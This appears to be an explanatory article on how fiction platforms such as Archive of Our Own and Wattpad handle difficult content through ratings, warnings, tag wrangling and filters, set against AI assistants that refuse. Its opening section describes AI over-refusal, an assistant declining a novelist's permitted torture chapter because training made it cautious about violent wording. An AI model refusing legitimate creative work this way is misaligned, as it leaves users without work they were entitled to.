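# Labeling and user-controlled filtering as alternatives to refusal for generated fiction

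## Refusing, labeling and filtering fiction: the background

Anyone who publishes fiction has to decide how to handle scenes that some readers want and others want to avoid, such as graphic violence, sex or abuse. Websites that host amateur fiction have had disputes over this for more than twenty years. One of them, Archive of Our Own (AO3), accepts almost any story and asks authors to describe it well enough that readers can choose whether to read it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now also write fiction on request, and they mostly decide for the reader by either writing the scene or declining to.

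Suppose a novelist writing about a colonial war asks an assistant for a chapter in which an officer tortures a prisoner to get the names of his comrades.

Refusal here means that an AI system declines to write all or part of what the user asked for. A chapter that cuts away as the officer shuts the door is a partial refusal if the novelist asked for the scene inside the room. The provider decides what to refuse, mostly long before the request, when it trains the model and writes the rules. At the time of the request, the system has only the conversation and perhaps a few facts about the account, so it usually cannot tell whether the user is really writing a novel. If the provider's own rules would have allowed the chapter, the refusal is an over-refusal.

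Instead of refusing, an assistant can write the chapter and label it, for example with "graphic violence, torture" above the text. A label is any description that accompanies a story so that readers can choose or avoid it, including ratings ("Explicit"), warnings and tags. The reader then decides whether to read the story based only on the label, which may be wrong or too vague to be much use.

The last option is for the assistant to write the chapter only for people whose settings allow it. A content setting stores a user's choice about what an AI system may write for them. The user still decides, but in general terms and before anyone has thought of this officer and this prisoner. The provider keeps considerable control because it chooses which settings exist, what their defaults are and who may change them.

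One commercial example of such a setting is the filter on Storychat (2026), a service for AI storytelling and character chat. The filter is on by default. To turn it off, a user must switch a toggle and then tick a box to confirm being 18 or older. Users under 18 cannot turn it off, and nobody can do so in the iPhone and Android apps, so mature stories are available only on the web. Even with the filter off, the company prohibits pornographic content and any sexualization of minors.

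"Filter" can mean a restriction the provider sets or one the reader adds. Storychat's provider sets a filter that an adult may remove. On AO3, a reader can add an exclusion filter to hide every story that carries a given label. Both kinds of filter depend on someone labeling the text correctly, but a reader who does nothing gets the restricted version on Storychat and nearly everything on AO3.

In this setting, consent means that a reader agrees to read material knowing in advance what kind it is. This requires a label accurate enough to inform the reader and a reader able to consent, which is why age matters so much. The consent covers only the reader, not any real person the story depicts.

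Archives and assistants also differ in who reads the story. On AO3, one person writes a story and thousands of strangers may come across it later. The novelist already knows that her chapter contains torture because she asked for it, so she learns little from a label. A label could help her when the model goes further than she expected, or when an interactive story drifts over many exchanges into something she never requested. It could also help whoever reads the text after her. Evidence from archives therefore applies only partly to assistants.

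### How an assistant comes to refuse

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text. At that point it has no settled policy on torture scenes, and it will often continue one if the preceding text leads that way. Developers add refusal afterwards by training the model on example answers, some of which decline a request, and then on preferences. In preference training, people, or another model working from written rules, compare answers to the same request, and the preferred kind becomes more likely. If the raters reward caution whenever a request looks violent, the model may become cautious about anything with violent wording, including a war novel that superficially resembles a threat. Written rules guide the raters, serve as training material, and appear in the instructions that the company running the product places ahead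 of each conversation. Many providers also check the request and the reply with classifiers, which are separate programs that assign a text to one or more categories and can block a chapter that the model would have written.

The novelist sees much the same result whether an instruction, a classifier or the model's training stopped her, but the difference matters to a provider that wants to offer settings. The provider can change an instruction from one user to the next, and can make a classifier stricter for one account than for another. Behavior trained into the model itself applies to every user, unless the developer has also trained the model to relax it when the instructions permit.

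### Why fans built their own archive

Fan fiction is fiction that fans write about characters and settings from existing books, films, games or television. Disputes over what it may contain are older than the web. Fanlore's *Timeline of Fandom Purges and Site Restrictions*, a page in a fan history wiki, records that in 1977 Paramount began writing to the editors of a *Star Trek* fan magazine to demand that they stop publishing. In 1981 Lucasfilm told the publishers of *Star Wars* fan magazines that they could continue if they left out pornographic stories, according to Macy's essay for the American free-speech organization FIRE, *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*.

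Online, the pressure came from the sites that hosted the stories. FanFiction.Net, which opened in 1998 and became the biggest general archive, at first let authors use the American film industry's adults-only rating, NC-17, but banned stories with that rating in September 2002. The ban removed the label along with the stories, so writers of sexual material who stayed on the site had a reason to file it one rating lower, where the rating was less informative to readers. Macy writes that the site still purges adult content, although it has an "M" rating for mature stories.

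LiveJournal, a blogging site where much of fandom then gathered, instead suspended roughly 500 journals at the end of May 2007, after outside campaigners complained that it was sheltering paedophiles. It relied heavily on the interests that users had listed in their profiles. The suspensions removed communities for sexual fan fiction, a group for discussing Nabokov's *Lolita* and some support groups for survivors of abuse. The company apologized within days and restored many of the journals. Users had listed their interests so that others could find or avoid them, but describing those interests honestly now put their journals at risk of suspension. Any labeling system faces the same difficulty, because authors will describe their work candidly only if the description does not get it deleted.

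The third grievance was about money. In 2007 a group of men launched FanLib, a site meant to profit from fan fiction that a community made up mostly of women had been sharing for free. *An Archive of Their Own*, by Fiesler, Morrison and Bruckman, traces the history of AO3 through interviews with 28 of its users, developers and staff, who agreed that it started with a blog post. Naomi Novik, a fantasy novelist and fan writer, published the post on May 17, 2007. She complained that FanLib's board included no women and no one who read or wrote fan fiction, and she wrote that fans needed "a central archive of our own." The post drew more than 600 comments.

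That date is nearly two weeks before the LiveJournal suspensions, so the suspensions made the idea more urgent but cannot have prompted it, although short histories of AO3 sometimes imply that they did. An earlier attempt was a *Harry Potter* archive that one of the interviewees helped to create in 2001, largely in response to rule changes at FanFiction.Net. According to Fiesler and colleagues, Novik's proposal was new in its scale. The archive was to take stories from every fandom and have an organization behind it that could defend its users against legal challenges.

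The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a fan-run nonprofit, runs AO3. The site launched in 2008 and opened to the public in a test version in 2009. Volunteers wrote nearly all of its code and still do most of the work of running it. OTW (2025) counted 944 of them that June.

AO3's rules reflect its founders' experience. Its *Terms of Service* set "maximum inclusiveness of fanwork content" as the goal. The OTW does not check stories before they appear, and users accept that they may encounter material that is "offensive, atrocious, immoral, obscene, triggering, blasphemous, bigoted, erroneous" or otherwise objectionable. AO3's *Content Policy* (2026) says, "Unless it violates some other policy, we will not remove Content for offensiveness." The site carries no paid advertising and does not sell user data, so fewer outsiders can influence what it hosts.

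AO3 has more content requirements than the two Macy counts, which are that a work be fan-made and that it be the poster's own. Its terms also forbid commercial activity and refer to a policy on illegal and inappropriate content. Some tags are mandatory, including a small set of warnings, and administrators may add or edit tags if an author breaks the rules on these. AO3 therefore refuses some things, but it does not refuse a story for being cruel or disgusting.

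AO3's stated reason concerns enforcement more than literature. In a passage that Macy quotes, AO3 argues that people apply content rules with bias even when the rules are meant to fight discrimination, and gives the example of hate-speech rules on social media that end up silencing minorities who complain of racism. The argument has some force because it holds even for someone who thinks a given story is worthless. But it is an argument only against removal, and readers on such a site still depend on labels to avoid what they don't want to read.

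The archive has grown substantially under these rules. Fiesler and colleagues report just over 2 million works and nearly 750,000 users in 2016. Macy, writing no later than early 2026, gives 16.7 million works and more than 10 million users. Minkel (2026), in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*, reports about 18 million works by November 2026. The archive's size shows that a very permissive archive can attract a mass readership, though it doesn't prove that readers are content with the labels.

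### Wattpad's 2026 rule

Commercial platforms have kept moving the other way. Tumblr, the blogging site where many fans had moved after LiveJournal, banned adult images in December 2018, and Fortune (2018) reported users' fears for LGBTQ erotic art. The ban did not cover written erotica. In August 2026 Wattpad, a popular site for original and fan fiction, tightened its rules on written content.

Wattpad already used both labels and a prohibition. Authors mark a story as "Mature" or for "Everyone" and add their own tags, which readers use to search. The mature rating means 17 and over, but the British child-safety organization Internet Matters warns parents that younger users can still open those stories. Wattpad told its writers that from April 15, 2024, characters in sexual scenes would have to be at least 18, though younger characters could still kiss and hold hands.

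The 2026 guidelines add a test of purpose for sexual content. *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* (Keisha D, 2026) quotes them as banning stories "created primarily for sexual arousal." According to *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad's Updated Explicit Content Policy* (Parrish, 2026), an article for the games and culture site Kotaku, explicit scenes between adults are acceptable if the sexual content "supports the story" and is "not the main purpose." The guidelines also rule out sexual coercion and non-consensual acts that a story glorifies.

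Wattpad describes all this as a clarification of an unchanged stance. Gav (2026), in the fan newsletter *The Rec Center #555*, reports the company's assurance that it has not "banned smut." The company has a point about characters' ages, since that rule dates from 2024. The purpose test is harder to dismiss, because "porn without plot," a large and well-loved genre of fan fiction, fails it by definition. Parrish agrees that this is not a blanket ban, but she suspects a commercial motive because Wattpad sells subscriptions and makes deals with publishers and television producers, and so depends on payment companies that have pressed other sites to drop legal sexual content. Wattpad has not given this as a reason.

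Critics object mainly that nobody can apply the test consistently. Parrish asks how much plot is enough, and whether a story would pass if Spock were in *pon farr*, the Vulcan mating cycle, when he visits the captain's quarters at night. Keisha D, who writes for the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, a group that campaigns against restrictions on fiction, calls the standard impossible to measure. She expects writers to remove intimacy from their stories in advance, and moderators to judge queer stories gratuitous more readily than straight ones. She offers no figures from Wattpad for either prediction, and the rule was a month old when she wrote.

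Labeling also requires judgment, so subjectivity alone is a weak objection to Wattpad's rule. Two honest authors can disagree about whether a scene is "Mature" or "Explicit." A stronger objection is that moderators applying the rule must judge the purpose of the whole story, while an author choosing a rating judges what is on the page. A moderator's mistake also has worse consequences, since it removes the story, whereas a wrong rating surprises some readers. An AI assistant that applied a test of purpose to the war novelist's request would be in a worse position than the moderator because it would not have the rest of the book.

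Many Wattpad writers left for AO3, or threatened to, and some AO3 users worried that the newcomers would report every story that shocked them. AO3 responded that it had "no plans to change the content we allow," in a statement quoted in *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (Parrish, 2026). It added that it removes only works that break its terms, and that the number of reports against a story does not affect the decision. Parrish advised the new arrivals to learn the tags and filter out whatever they did not want to see.

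## Ratings and required warnings on Archive of Our Own

Anyone who posts a story on AO3 must fill in a rating field, which describes how intense or adult the story is, and an Archive warnings field, which covers four specific kinds of content. Authors can mention anything else, such as suicide or spiders, in additional tags, which are optional labels in their own words.

The current rules took effect on November 19, 2024, and a copy of AO3's content policy dated July 29, 2026 still lists that effective date. To change the rules, the OTW must publish the proposed text, take public comments for at least two weeks and hold a board vote. The volunteer Policy & Abuse committee enforces the rules.

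### Five ratings and one enforced boundary

AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* defines the five ratings. "General Audiences" stories should suit all ages, and "Teen and Up Audiences" stories may be inappropriate for children under 13. "Mature" stories may contain adult themes such as sex and violence, and "Explicit" stories may treat the same themes in graphic detail. Authors who don't want to choose can leave a story at the default, "Not Rated," so a story with that label could be anything from a sweet coffee-shop romance to extremely graphic pornography.

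The committee enforces only one boundary among the five ratings. An author may not rate a story "General" or "Teen" if it contains graphic sex, violence or other adult content. The boundary matters because stories with those two ratings open without a warning. For the other three ratings, readers see a notice that the story may contain adult content and have to select "Yes, Continue" to open it. Registered users can turn the notice off.

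On either side of that boundary, authors choose their own ratings. According to AO3's guide to ratings and warnings (2025), the committee will not make an author change "General" to "Teen," or "Mature" to "Explicit," because people "disagree passionately" about what younger audiences should see, as the FAQ puts it. Volunteers therefore don't have to settle those disagreements. The committee still has to judge what counts as graphic, but it leaves a rating alone if the work only refers to adult material.

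An author can't rate chapters separately, so one explicit scene in an otherwise gentle story sets the whole story's rating. The committee also promises to ignore the characters' gender and sexual identity, because other sites have often treated a romance between two women as more adult than the same romance between a woman and a man.

A rating conveys only how intense a work is. A torture chapter in a war novel and a detailed scene of consensual sex could both be rated "Explicit," so a reader who wants one but not the other has to check the warnings.

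### Four warnings and two other labels

AO3 has no default warning. Before posting, an author must choose at least one of six labels, four of which name specific content.

| Archive warning | The author must warn if | No warning needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphic Depictions of Violence | the story shows graphic violence "onscreen" | violence that characters only mention, or that happens out of view |
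| Major Character Death | a character with a major presence in the story is dead by the end, or the story centers on a death that came before it | a death that a later, already posted chapter reverses |
| Rape/Non-Con | the story shows sex with someone clearly unwilling or forced | references to rape; unclear or dubious consent |
| Underage Sex | the story depicts or describes sexual activity involving a human under 18 | kissing and dating; sex out of view; characters who may be adults |

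These tests depend mostly on the fan's story, not on the book or film it is based on. A character with a single line in the film counts as a major character in a story about his funeral. A character who is 15 in the original books counts as an adult in a fan story unless the story gives some sign of his age, such as being set during his school years. Ages are counted in Earth years, regardless of the law in the reader's country or the story's setting. The committee lets writers decide how to treat elves and robots, and whether a vampire has died.

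AO3 renamed its "Underage" warning "Underage Sex" in 2024. AO3 (2024) announced that the warning's meaning and enforcement would not change, and that the site would relabel existing stories automatically. Authors who disliked the new wording could switch to the label for unspecified warnings. AO3 allows stories with this warning under US law and leaves readers in other countries to follow their own laws.

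If none of the four warnings applies to a story, its author selects "No Archive Warnings Apply." The story may still refer briefly to a rape or a killing, and it may contain any amount of cruelty that the four warnings don't cover. When AO3 (2009) explained the system to its early users, it cautioned them that the label did not mean a story was "safe." Authors can also select the label together with a specific warning, which some do to indicate that a story contains a major character's death but nothing covered by the other three warnings. The specific warning then takes precedence, and the committee advises readers not to infer anything from the combination.

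The sixth label, "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings," means the story may contain all four kinds of content, or none. An author might use it to protect a plot twist, or because she isn't sure whether a scene counts. She can also combine it with a specific warning, so that readers learn about a rape scene but not who dies.

### What the opt-out does for enforcement

AO3 once let authors opt out in two ways, by declining to use the warnings or by selecting "Choose Not To Warn for Some Content." Users found the difference confusing, and the archive merged the two options in December 2009. Since then, authors may withhold the details but may not imply that a story is free of something it contains.

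Without the blanket opt-out label, the committee would have to require authors to disclose a hero's death at the top of the page. Many authors would resist, and volunteers would have to decide exactly which warnings each disputed story needed. Because authors can use this label, a volunteer has to establish only that a story clearly contains one of the four kinds of content that require a warning and carries neither the matching warning nor the blanket label. Adding the blanket label then corrects the omission without revealing the plot, and under AO3's content policy it always satisfies the warning requirement.

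The committee also never makes an author lower a rating or remove a warning. Ratings and warnings mean that a story "may contain" something, so an author is free to rate an innocent story "Explicit" or to warn of a death when nobody dies. AO3 does remove the names of fandoms that have nothing to do with the story. Leaving unnecessary warnings in place saves a great deal of work, because a volunteer can use a single passage to prove that a warning is missing but would have to read the entire story to prove that one isn't needed. But readers who filter out a warning also lose the stories that don't need it.

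Enforcement is also AO3's main reason for requiring only four warnings. In 2009 it cited practical, historical and technical reasons, and said that "the bottom line is enforceability." Its 2025 guide describes the four as a balance between the warnings users most often wanted and what a small volunteer team could apply consistently. *An archive of whose own?* (Lothian and Stanfill, 2021) traces the list to fierce arguments between fans who thought warnings would spoil their stories and fans who would not read without knowing in detail what to expect. The first group got the opt-out, and the second got a guarantee that they could avoid the four things if they also avoided every story under the blanket label.

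Having few volunteers is a good reason to keep the list short, but it does not explain the choice of these four warnings. That choice later became the subject of a much larger dispute.

### From a report to a corrected label

The committee reviews only stories that someone has reported, so readers often discover a missing warning by reading the content they wanted to avoid.

A reader who finds a missing warning can leave the author a polite comment or fill in a report form, which requires an email address but no account. The committee that handles reports asks for a link and a short quotation that a volunteer can search for. If a character dies, the report should name the character. If the "Underage Sex" warning is missing, the report should identify both the sexual passage and the passage that shows the character's age.

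A volunteer then looks for the content, because the committee acts only on what it has confirmed itself. In the guide's example, a reader reports an 80,000-word story and writes only "contains rape." If the volunteer can't easily find the scene, the committee will probably ask the reader for more information, and it closes the report if she sends none. Only content already in the story counts, so an additional tag about a planned death at the end is not evidence if nobody has died yet. In borderline cases the committee accepts the author's judgment.

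When the committee agrees that a label is missing or wrong, it emails the author and asks for a correction. It never comments on the story itself or contacts the author on social media, and it generally doesn't tell authors about reports it rejects. If the author doesn't make the change, the committee changes a wrong rating to "Not Rated" and adds "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" where a warning is missing, leaving any existing warnings in place. The author or the person who complained can appeal by replying to the email with evidence. An administrator who took no part in the first decision reviews the appeal and makes the final decision.

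AO3 does not delete stories for poor labeling. The content policy allows administrators to hide a story, but the committee says it very rarely penalizes an account over labels. When it does, the author has usually undone the committee's corrections, or has mislabeled stories repeatedly or to harass someone. Unlike LiveJournal's users in 2007, authors on AO3 therefore risk nothing by labeling honestly, but they also risk little by labeling carelessly.

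The main weakness is slow enforcement. The committee admits that a report can take several months and that not every report gets a reply. It also says that wrong ratings and warnings "are a problem on AO3," yet it asks users not to go looking for them, because duplicate reports slow the volunteers down. Keaten (2026), in the Associated Press article *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*, gives the OTW's count of nearly 2.6 million new works in 2025, or about 7,000 a day. A popular story could easily reach most of its readers before a volunteer reviews a complaint about it.

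### The rules applied to one story

Suppose an author is posting a twelve-chapter story about three adult soldiers. In chapter 2, one soldier tells a friend that an officer raped her years ago, but the story never shows the assault. Chapter 5 describes a knife fight in gory detail. In chapter 8, one of the three appears to die, and in chapter 11 readers learn that he survived.

Because of the knife fight, the author can't rate the story "General" or "Teen" and must choose "Mature," "Explicit" or "Not Rated." She must also apply either "Graphic Depictions of Violence" or the blanket label. The assault requires no warning because the story only refers to it. She may still select "Rape/Non-Con," since the committee never objects to an unnecessary warning, or write her own tag, such as "past rape."

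Whether the author must label the death depends on which chapters she has posted. After she posts chapter 8, the soldier is dead as far as readers can see, so she needs "Major Character Death" or the blanket label even if she has already written chapter 11, which reveals that he survived. AO3 suggests the blanket label in this situation. Once she posts chapter 11, she no longer needs either label for the death. If she had saved his survival for a sequel, the first work would still need one of the labels, because warnings apply to each work separately.

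The finished story could therefore carry only "Mature" and "Graphic Depictions of Violence." If a reader who wants to avoid any fiction involving rape excluded both "Rape/Non-Con" and the blanket label, this story would still appear in her results. Only an optional tag could help her filter it out, and the committee doesn't enforce optional tags.

If the author had instead chosen "Teen" and "No Archive Warnings Apply," the committee would respond to a successful complaint by changing the rating to "Not Rated" and adding the blanket label, but it would not remove "No Archive Warnings Apply." A reader would see both warning labels and have to know that the blanket label overrides the other.

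### Vague labels and doubtful consent

The blanket label is deliberately vague. A reader who sees it can't tell whether the story contains a surprise death or the rape of a child. AO3 responds that readers still get a warning, though a less detailed one, and that anyone who must avoid one of the four things should also avoid stories with the blanket label. In 2009 it told authors that some readers might skip their stories as a result. Readers can also check how others have described a story in bookmarks, though bookmark tags do not affect an ordinary search for stories.

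This works well for a reader who wants to be safe and can give up some stories she would have liked. It is little help to a reader who doesn't mind a death but can't face a rape scene, because she has to skip the whole category or take the risk.

The rules on consent have a more serious gap, because it can affect even cautious readers. "Rape/Non-Con" is mandatory only if a character is clearly unwilling or forced. It is optional for "dubcon," fans' word for dubious consent, which includes stock plots where a drug or a threat of death drives two characters to have sex. A sexual relationship between an adult and a 15-year-old requires "Underage Sex," but it requires "Rape/Non-Con" only if the story clearly presents the younger character as unwilling, even if the law would treat the relationship as statutory rape. A reader can therefore open a story marked "No Archive Warnings Apply," with no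 other warning, and find a scene between adults that she would call rape.

In 2009, AO3 said that dubcon (dubious consent) was probably the additional warning users requested most, and that it had discussed the idea many times. It decided against a mandatory warning because dubcon refers, by definition, to unclear cases, and it did not want to punish an author over a definition. Punishment is less of a concern under the current procedure, which usually results only in another label on the story. But the committee would still have to rule on thousands of ambiguous scenes, and two volunteers could easily read the same scene differently. AO3 encourages authors to tag dubcon voluntarily, reasoning that they tend to know when they have written it.

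### Racism and the choice of four

The criticism that has most damaged the OTW is that authors must warn readers about graphic violence but not about racism. Stanfill (2024), in *The Platformization of Fandom and its Discontents*, treats this as a value judgment by the archive's builders, who made some labels mandatory and the rest optional. Lothian and Stanfill quote a fan critic, Deepa D., who observed in 2009 that fandom immediately understood the force of a phrase like "character rape" but did not feel the same horror at the words "colonial" or "Oriental."

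In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, an open letter asking AO3 to deal with racist content gathered 1,663 signatures, including those of Lothian and Stanfill. The OTW apologized to Black fans and other fans of color and announced planned changes. As part of these changes, AO3 promised to reassess the existing warnings and to discuss new ones, which it called "an extremely complex issue in terms of definition, implementation, and sustainable enforcement."

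Three years later, many fans thought too little had happened. End OTW Racism's *Second Action Wrap-Up* says that five people started the campaign in May 2023, after renewed discussion on Twitter. They organized a protest from May 17 to 31 to hold the OTW to its promises. Stanfill reports that the campaign cited a story containing slurs against Indigenous people, which its author had written to lash out at fans of color. It also cited writers of hockey stories who had answered criticism of racism with racial slurs.

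The campaign demanded stronger harassment rules, a policy on "extremely racist and extremely bigoted" stories, a diversity consultant within months, and more openness about progress. It did not demand a mandatory warning for racism. The proposed policy on stories would cover deliberate hatred and harassment, but not stories that repeat a stereotype by accident.

In June 2023, AO3 (2023) admitted that the work had been slow and that people of color had suffered most from the delay. It pointed to new tools for muting users, blocking their comments and closing comment threads. On December 26, 2025, AO3 (2025) announced that the OTW had kept the last of its 2020 promises. By then it had expanded the blocking tools, given the committee more flexibility over harassment, and hired an outside firm to audit its culture. It also reported that it had "reviewed the existing mandatory Archive warnings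 and considered new ones." It added none and did not explain why in the announcement.

The OTW kept its promise as worded, but the list stayed the same. The policy on stories also did not change in the way the campaign wanted. AO3 still does not remove stories for being offensive, although it prohibits harassment, including in stories, and content that urges real harm to real people. Keaten's November 2026 report still lists racism among the criticisms of the archive.

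Stanfill supports the campaign's aims but doubts that its policy would be as simple to run as the campaign suggested, because someone would have to decide which stories were racist enough to act on. Lothian and Stanfill argue that few white fans know enough to judge, so the work would fall to fans of color, who are also most likely to suffer from reading the stories.

A mandatory warning that a story is itself racist would face much the same difficulty. Volunteers would have to interpret the story, and an author who had used a stereotype without noticing would not think to add the warning. Racist abuse or violence on the page would be easier to check, because a reader could report a slur or a lynching to the committee with a short quotation, just as she reports a stabbing. AO3's argument from enforceability is therefore weak against a warning for such content. This warning would apply equally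 to novels that condemn colonial racism and novels that celebrate it, but the violence warning already applies whether a story condemns or celebrates the violence.

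## How volunteers sort tags and how readers filter by them

To avoid anything not covered by AO3's four required warnings, a reader depends on additional tags, where authors may type anything they like. For the same kind of scene, one author writes "Torture" and another writes "they hurt him until he talks." A library would avoid this by having catalogers choose from a fixed list of subject headings. AO3 keeps the authors' wording, and volunteers called tag wranglers link the tags that mean the same thing.

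Librarians use the term "folksonomy" for labels that users make up. The information scientist Julia Bullard calls a system like AO3's, in which people then organize those labels by hand, a "curated folksonomy". The idea of letting people control the tags on stories they post is older than the archive. Coppa (2026), in *An Archive Of Our Own \o/!*, reprints the list of features from Novik's 2007 post, which included this idea.

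### How a wrangler links a tag

AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines* define a canonical tag as the master tag for a group of synonyms. AO3 suggests canonical tags to authors as they type, and readers can select them in the filters. A synonym is a tag that a wrangler has attached to a canonical tag because the two share a meaning. Synonyms include alternative spellings, abbreviations and some related ideas. Wranglers can't change the wording of an author's tag, but a reader who selects the canonical tag also finds stories tagged with its synonyms. A story tagged "a lil angst" therefore appears under "Angst," and one tagged "anidala" appears under the full names of the *Star Wars* couple Padmé Amidala and Anakin Skywalker.

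When an author uses a tag that nobody has used before, it goes to the wranglers of the fandom the author named on the story, who work through new tags in queues called bins. As AO3's *International Volunteer Day* (2026) explains, the wrangler first decides whether the tag belongs to one fandom, like "the Force," or expresses a general idea, like "planets." General ideas go into a category called "No Fandom." The wrangler then looks for a canonical tag with the same meaning and, if there isn't one, considers making the new tag canonical.

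Wranglers normally sort tags without reading the stories, and AO3 tells prospective volunteers that there is generally no reason to open a story unless one of its tags is confusing. Wranglers also need to sort most tags only once, because the link applies automatically when another author uses the same wording. These two shortcuts make the work feasible on an archive that gains about 7,000 stories a day. The committee that handles missing warnings can't use either one, because it must find the relevant scene in each story. But wranglers who see only the tag are unlikely to notice when it is inaccurate. If an author jokingly tags a story about a bad haircut "Torture," the story goes under "Torture."

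Linking tags also loses some detail. An author who writes "a lil angst" means the story is only slightly sad, but a reader who excludes "Angst" filters it out along with the most harrowing stories. Wranglers have debated whether "Wolf Steve" and "Dog Steve" are similar enough to share a canonical tag. If the two shared one, a reader couldn't use it to exclude the wolves and keep the dogs. Each such decision makes filtering more convenient for some readers or more precise for others. The guidelines allow for this tradeoff because their goal is clarity and ease of use for as many people as possible, not "a perfect tagging scheme."

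### Broader tags, narrower tags and tags left alone

When one canonical tag covers a broader subject than another, wranglers can make the broader tag a metatag and the narrower one its subtag. If they made "Waterboarding" a subtag of "Torture," selecting "Torture" would return stories with either tag, but selecting "Waterboarding" would return only stories with that tag or its synonyms.

Exclusion works the same way. A reader who excluded "Waterboarding" would still see a story with waterboarding if its author had tagged it only "Torture." Excluding the broadest tag available is therefore safer for someone who badly wants to avoid a subject, though it also removes stories she might have enjoyed. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) gives the example of excluding "Child Abuse," which also removes stories tagged "Abused Children" or "Canonical Child Abuse." In the last tag, "canonical"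 means that the abuse happens in the original book or show, and is unrelated to the wrangling term.

Metatags also help with ambiguous names. "The Avengers" could mean a British spy series or a team of American superheroes, so wranglers usually keep the ambiguous name as a metatag and put more specific tags below it. They also had to separate uses of "Hurricanes" that meant the weather from those that meant the hockey team.

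Wranglers leave some tags unlinked. In AO3's *Five Things an OTW Volunteer Said* (2025), a wrangler says she does this when a tag contains too many concepts or when no suitable canonical tag exists. She only files such tags under the right fandom. Readers can understand a tag like "torture then soup then feelings", but an exclusion filter for "Torture" would not catch it. The author could fix this by splitting the tag into three.

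### One theme in four wordings

Four hypothetical war stories each contain a scene of torture and have a single additional tag. One is tagged "Torture," which is already canonical, and the other three each have a new tag. The stories' titles, summaries and notes don't mention torture. A reader who wants to avoid it can exclude the canonical tag, or search by keyword and exclude every story whose description contains a word beginning with "tortur."

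| Author's tag | Excluding "Torture" before linking | Excluding words that begin with "tortur" | Excluding "Torture" after linking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torture | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| tw torture | still visible | hidden | hidden |
| tortured for information | still visible | hidden | hidden |
| they hurt him until he talks | still visible | still visible | hidden |

Before the wrangler links the tags, the exclusion filter hides only one of the four stories. The keyword search hides more of them but misses the fourth wording. It would also wrongly hide a story whose summary says "no torture," and another whose author complains in the notes that the ending was torture to write. After the wrangler links the three new tags, the exclusion filter hides all four stories. The links help readers looking for such scenes just as much, because selecting "Torture" now brings up four stories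 instead of one.

The keyword search remains useful for tags that wranglers leave alone, such as the one about soup. A cautious reader would use both.

### Filters, muting and the adult-content notice

A tag's page on AO3 has a list of stories and a sidebar of filters. The sidebar shows the most common tags among those stories, and the reader can include or exclude any of them. To avoid a tag that isn't listed, she can type it into a separate box. She can filter by ratings and Archive warnings in the same way, and by the labels authors use when they decline to specify them.

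AO3 doesn't save these choices, so a reader who always wants to avoid torture has to exclude it again in every new search. AO3 suggests setting the filters once and bookmarking the results page in the browser. Some readers use third-party tools instead. This is an odd gap in a site that relies so heavily on readers to protect themselves, because a reader who forgets to set a filter may see the works it would have excluded.

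Muting does persist, and a reader who mutes another user no longer sees that person's stories, bookmarks or comments. To hide a single story, she has to create a "site skin," a piece of code that changes how AO3 looks when she is logged in, and paste the story's number into it. Both tools require her to already know which user or story she wants to avoid, so they are useful for preventing a second encounter.

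The notice in front of adult stories doesn't tell readers what kind of content to expect, and it appears only when they open a story, after they have seen its summary and tags in the search results. AO3 allows graphic summaries and tags as long as the story's rating and warnings cover them, and visitors without an account can read them unless the author has restricted the story to registered users.

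Novik's original proposal was somewhat stricter. It would have required people to register before reading adult stories, whereas anyone can click past the notice.

AO3 lets registered users who want to avoid spoilers hide warnings and additional tags. The stories still appear in their results.

### When nobody tagged the theme

If an author doesn't mention a theme anywhere in the story's description, none of these filters can find it. The keyword search covers the title, the author's name, the tags, the summary and the notes at the beginning and end of the work, but not the story itself or the notes on individual chapters. If an author warns about a suicide only in a note at the top of chapter 9, people already reading the story will see the warning, but a reader who filters by keyword can't use it to exclude the story.

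AO3 will not add a missing tag, because its enforcement committee has few volunteers and doubts that it could judge the accuracy of optional tags fairly. A reader can politely ask the author to add the tag, or check other people's bookmarks one story at a time.

Additional tags also have no equivalent of the blanket label that authors can use when they withhold a required warning. A story without the tag "Torture" might contain no torture, or its author might not have thought to mention it. A filter that excludes the tag lets the story through in both cases.

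Some readers report stories instead of filtering them out. According to AO3, more than 15% of the complaints its Policy & Abuse committee receives each year are about content that users find offensive but the rules allow. AO3 responds by pointing these users to the filters. The figure doesn't show how many of them had already tried the filters, or how many wanted the story removed.

### Who decides which tags readers can filter by

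Readers can't reliably filter for a theme until it has a canonical tag. Within a single fandom, wranglers usually follow the rule of three when deciding whether to create one. In AO3's *Spotlight on Tag Wrangling* (2025), a volunteer explains that at least three different users must have tagged the idea on three different works, and advises anyone who wants a new canonical tag to "get a couple of friends to make works about it." The rule keeps one-off jokes out of the filters, but it also means that the first readers to meet a rare and upsetting theme can't exclude it with a canonical tag.

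Tags for general ideas, called "No Fandom" tags, have to meet a stricter standard than other tags. The Tag Wrangling committee typically has to discuss each one, checking that users will understand it and that it doesn't duplicate an existing tag. Most of the subjects that people want to avoid, such as torture, suicide or spiders, are general ideas.

In 2025 the committee began announcing batches of new "No Fandom" tags under a faster method, with posts every month from August to November. Wranglers now review new tags regularly and handle the straightforward ones first. Renaming an existing canonical tag, or creating one on a more complex topic, takes longer because it needs more discussion. This is a sensible way to work through a backlog, but tags about consent or racism, which matter most to some readers, would probably count as complex.

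A new canonical tag is also incomplete at first, because wranglers have to find older tags with the same meaning and link them by hand. AO3 asked users to wait at least two months before reporting missing ones. During that time, a reader who excluded the new tag might reasonably think she had filtered out the subject, although many stories about it had yet to be linked.

Wranglers make larger changes to the guidelines in three phases. They discuss the problem, settle on the compromise that works for the widest range of fandoms, and then draft the new text. A revision of the rules for fandom metatags had reached the second phase by June 2025. A user asked about it in the *International Volunteer Day* questions, and the committee replied in January 2026 without giving a completion date.

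Ordinary readers have little formal say over tags. The OTW's members, who qualify by donating, elect its board of directors, but the wranglers settle questions about tags among themselves. Anyone who thinks a tag is linked wrongly can write to AO3's Support committee, which passes such requests on.

### The people who do the sorting

The OTW had 944 volunteers in June 2025, but that figure covers all its projects, so only some of them were wranglers. AO3 usually recruits wranglers three or four times a year. Applicants must be at least 18 and proficient in English. They answer sample wrangling questions instead of having an interview, and they are judged more on how they explain their answers than on the answers themselves.

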